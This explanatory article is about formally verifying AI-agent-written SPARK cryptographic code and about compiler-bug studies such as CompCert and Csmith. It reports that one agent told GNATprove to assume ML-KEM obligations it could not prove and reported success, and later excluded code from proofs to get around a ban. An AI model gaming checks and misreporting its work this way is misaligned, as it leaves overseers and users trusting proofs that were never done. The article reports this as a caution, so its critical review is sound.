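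A proof obligation is a single statement that the verifier has to prove, for example that a sum on a particular line cannot overflow. "Discharged" means proved. The total depends on how long the code is and how much someone tried to prove about it, so it does not measure security. A 1,800-line hash map (a table for looking up stored values) accounts for 5,039 obligations because GNATprove checked its functional correctness. The 15,000 lines of code for secure web connections and messaging account for 3,496, because GNATprove checked them only for run-time errors. A person wrote the hash map, so the agents' code accounts for 44,241 of the total.

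GNATprove established functional correctness for the hash functions SHA-2 and SHA-3, the cipher AES, the key-exchange function X25519, the hash map and some code that reads certificates. For nearly everything else, including ML-KEM, it proved only the absence of run-time errors: overflows, out-of-bounds accesses and reads of uninitialised data. One signature method also has a proof that it accepts its own first signature under a new key. None of the network protocols has been proved secure or correct as a protocol. Readers could easily infer otherwise from the words "Verified Security Software" in the paper's subtitle, though Philipp calls the step from verified to provably secure an open problem.

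The proofs cover the SPARK source code, which an unverified compiler turns into machine code. They do not cover the source of random numbers or the code for network connections. Automatic tools checked whether the running time of several of the cryptographic methods depends on secret data, but Philipp does not claim to have proved that it doesn't.

The agents wrote the specifications and a person reviewed them. At least two mistakes passed every proof. One was in SSH, a protocol for connecting securely to another computer. SSH derives each key by hashing four items in this order:

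hash(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ session identifier)

Here ‖ joins two items, *K* is the shared secret, *H* is a hash of the opening exchange, and *X* identifies the key to be derived. The agent put *X* before *H*. Nobody had specified the order, so no obligation covered it. The opening exchange depends only on *H*, so it still appeared to work, but decryption failed on the first encrypted packet exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent program. A test between two copies of the agent's program would probably have missed the mistake, since both would have derived the same wrong keys.

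The agent made the other mistake with FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method that comes in several sizes. It encoded two bits of the message in each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The official test values for the larger sizes exposed the error.

Philipp has published the code and proof files, so outsiders can repeat the proofs, although a full run takes hours. They should also look for shortcuts. When one agent could not prove some of the obligations for ML-KEM, it set GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Philipp then banned this in the instructions, but the agent instead excluded code from the proof in many places. Some exclusions are legitimate, so only the instructions and human review guard against the illegitimate ones.

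For the unproved properties, Philipp relies on official test values and connections to independent programs. These are good evidence because the agents' misunderstandings don't carry over to them. The agents also wrote their own tests, which nobody audited separately. An agent that misreads a standard can make the same mistake in the program and in its test.

An accurate sentence for a product page would be:

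> We used GNATprove to prove that our SPARK source code has no overflows, out-of-bounds accesses or uninitialised reads. We also used it to prove that our SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519 code computes what our specifications require. We have tested our network protocols against other software but have not proved them secure.

The figure of 49,280 is left out because buyers can't use it. The wording is "source code" because the claim doesn't cover the compiler, and "our specifications" so that buyers know somebody still has to compare the specifications with the published standards. The page should link to the other conditions, including those about timing.

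### When a verified product has a bug

Whether a bug in a verified product discredits verification depends on where the bug was, though people who have seen a few inflated claims may take any such bug as proof that verification is worthless. CompCert provides unusually good evidence on this because researchers have spent years trying to break it.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced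 wrong code for others.

CompCert was one of the 11. The first wrong result came from a function that returns the value of

-1 <= (1 && x)

In C, the expression in brackets is 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than both, the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, apparently because it treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in unverified code in the front end, which reads the source program.

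Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on offsets. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for an offset, so the lowest possible value is −32,768, but CompCert generated −44,432. The assembler, which turns the instructions into machine code, rejected the value, so the omission did not lead to a wrong program.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program and is covered by proofs. They had found middle-end bugs of this kind in every other compiler they tested. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith, a tool they had designed mainly to find such bugs. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

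CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so part of the difference may come from its simplicity. However, Csmith found two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM that appeared with optimisation switched off. A more serious limit is that Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the tests provide no evidence about those features. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proofs to cover the conversions between number types that had caused them.

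Later tests have found more bugs, but in much the same places. *Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (2016) reports 29 bugs that made CompCert crash, found in about three weeks. The developers confirmed all of them and soon fixed 25. A crash does not contradict a theorem that applies only when the compiler succeeds. According to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), intensive fuzzing had still not found a bug in the verified parts.

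Monniaux and Boulmé reached the same conclusion when they examined CompCert's trusted computing base. Most of the bugs they describe were in the last stage, which expands some instructions and prints them as text. One of these bugs silently produced wrong code for copying memory on four processor families, so CompCert's users can still get a wrong program.

They also found errors in the specification of which registers (small storage slots in the processor) certain instructions overwrite. These errors had apparently never led to wrong code, but a programmer could have added a new optimisation, proved it correct using the faulty specification, and made CompCert generate wrong programs. Bugs still turn up. The 2026 release notes for AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* list corrections to the front end's handling of switch statements and to arithmetic done during compilation.

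*Keel* (2026) reports a newer experiment, which compares a verified program, also called Keel, with an unverified one that does the same job. Both check proofs attached to small programs that users want to run inside an operating-system kernel. Keel's developers fuzzed both checkers with about 64 million deliberately altered proofs. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The fuzzing exposed at least five bugs in the unverified checker, and a 180-byte file could make it read an invalid address, which would cause a fault in the kernel. The paper says such fuzzing is meant to test "what the proof trusts", such as the compiler and the model of the programming language.

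A better argument against verification is the effort it takes. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods until about 2015, then moved to fuzzing, which quickly found real bugs in projects with millions of lines of code. An early version of CompCert, by contrast, needed more than five lines of proof for every line of the compiler. For many products, testing was a better use of the same effort. Donaldson thinks AI may change this, because language models have become good at writing proofs that a separate program can check, and has begun a project to build verified software for running such models.
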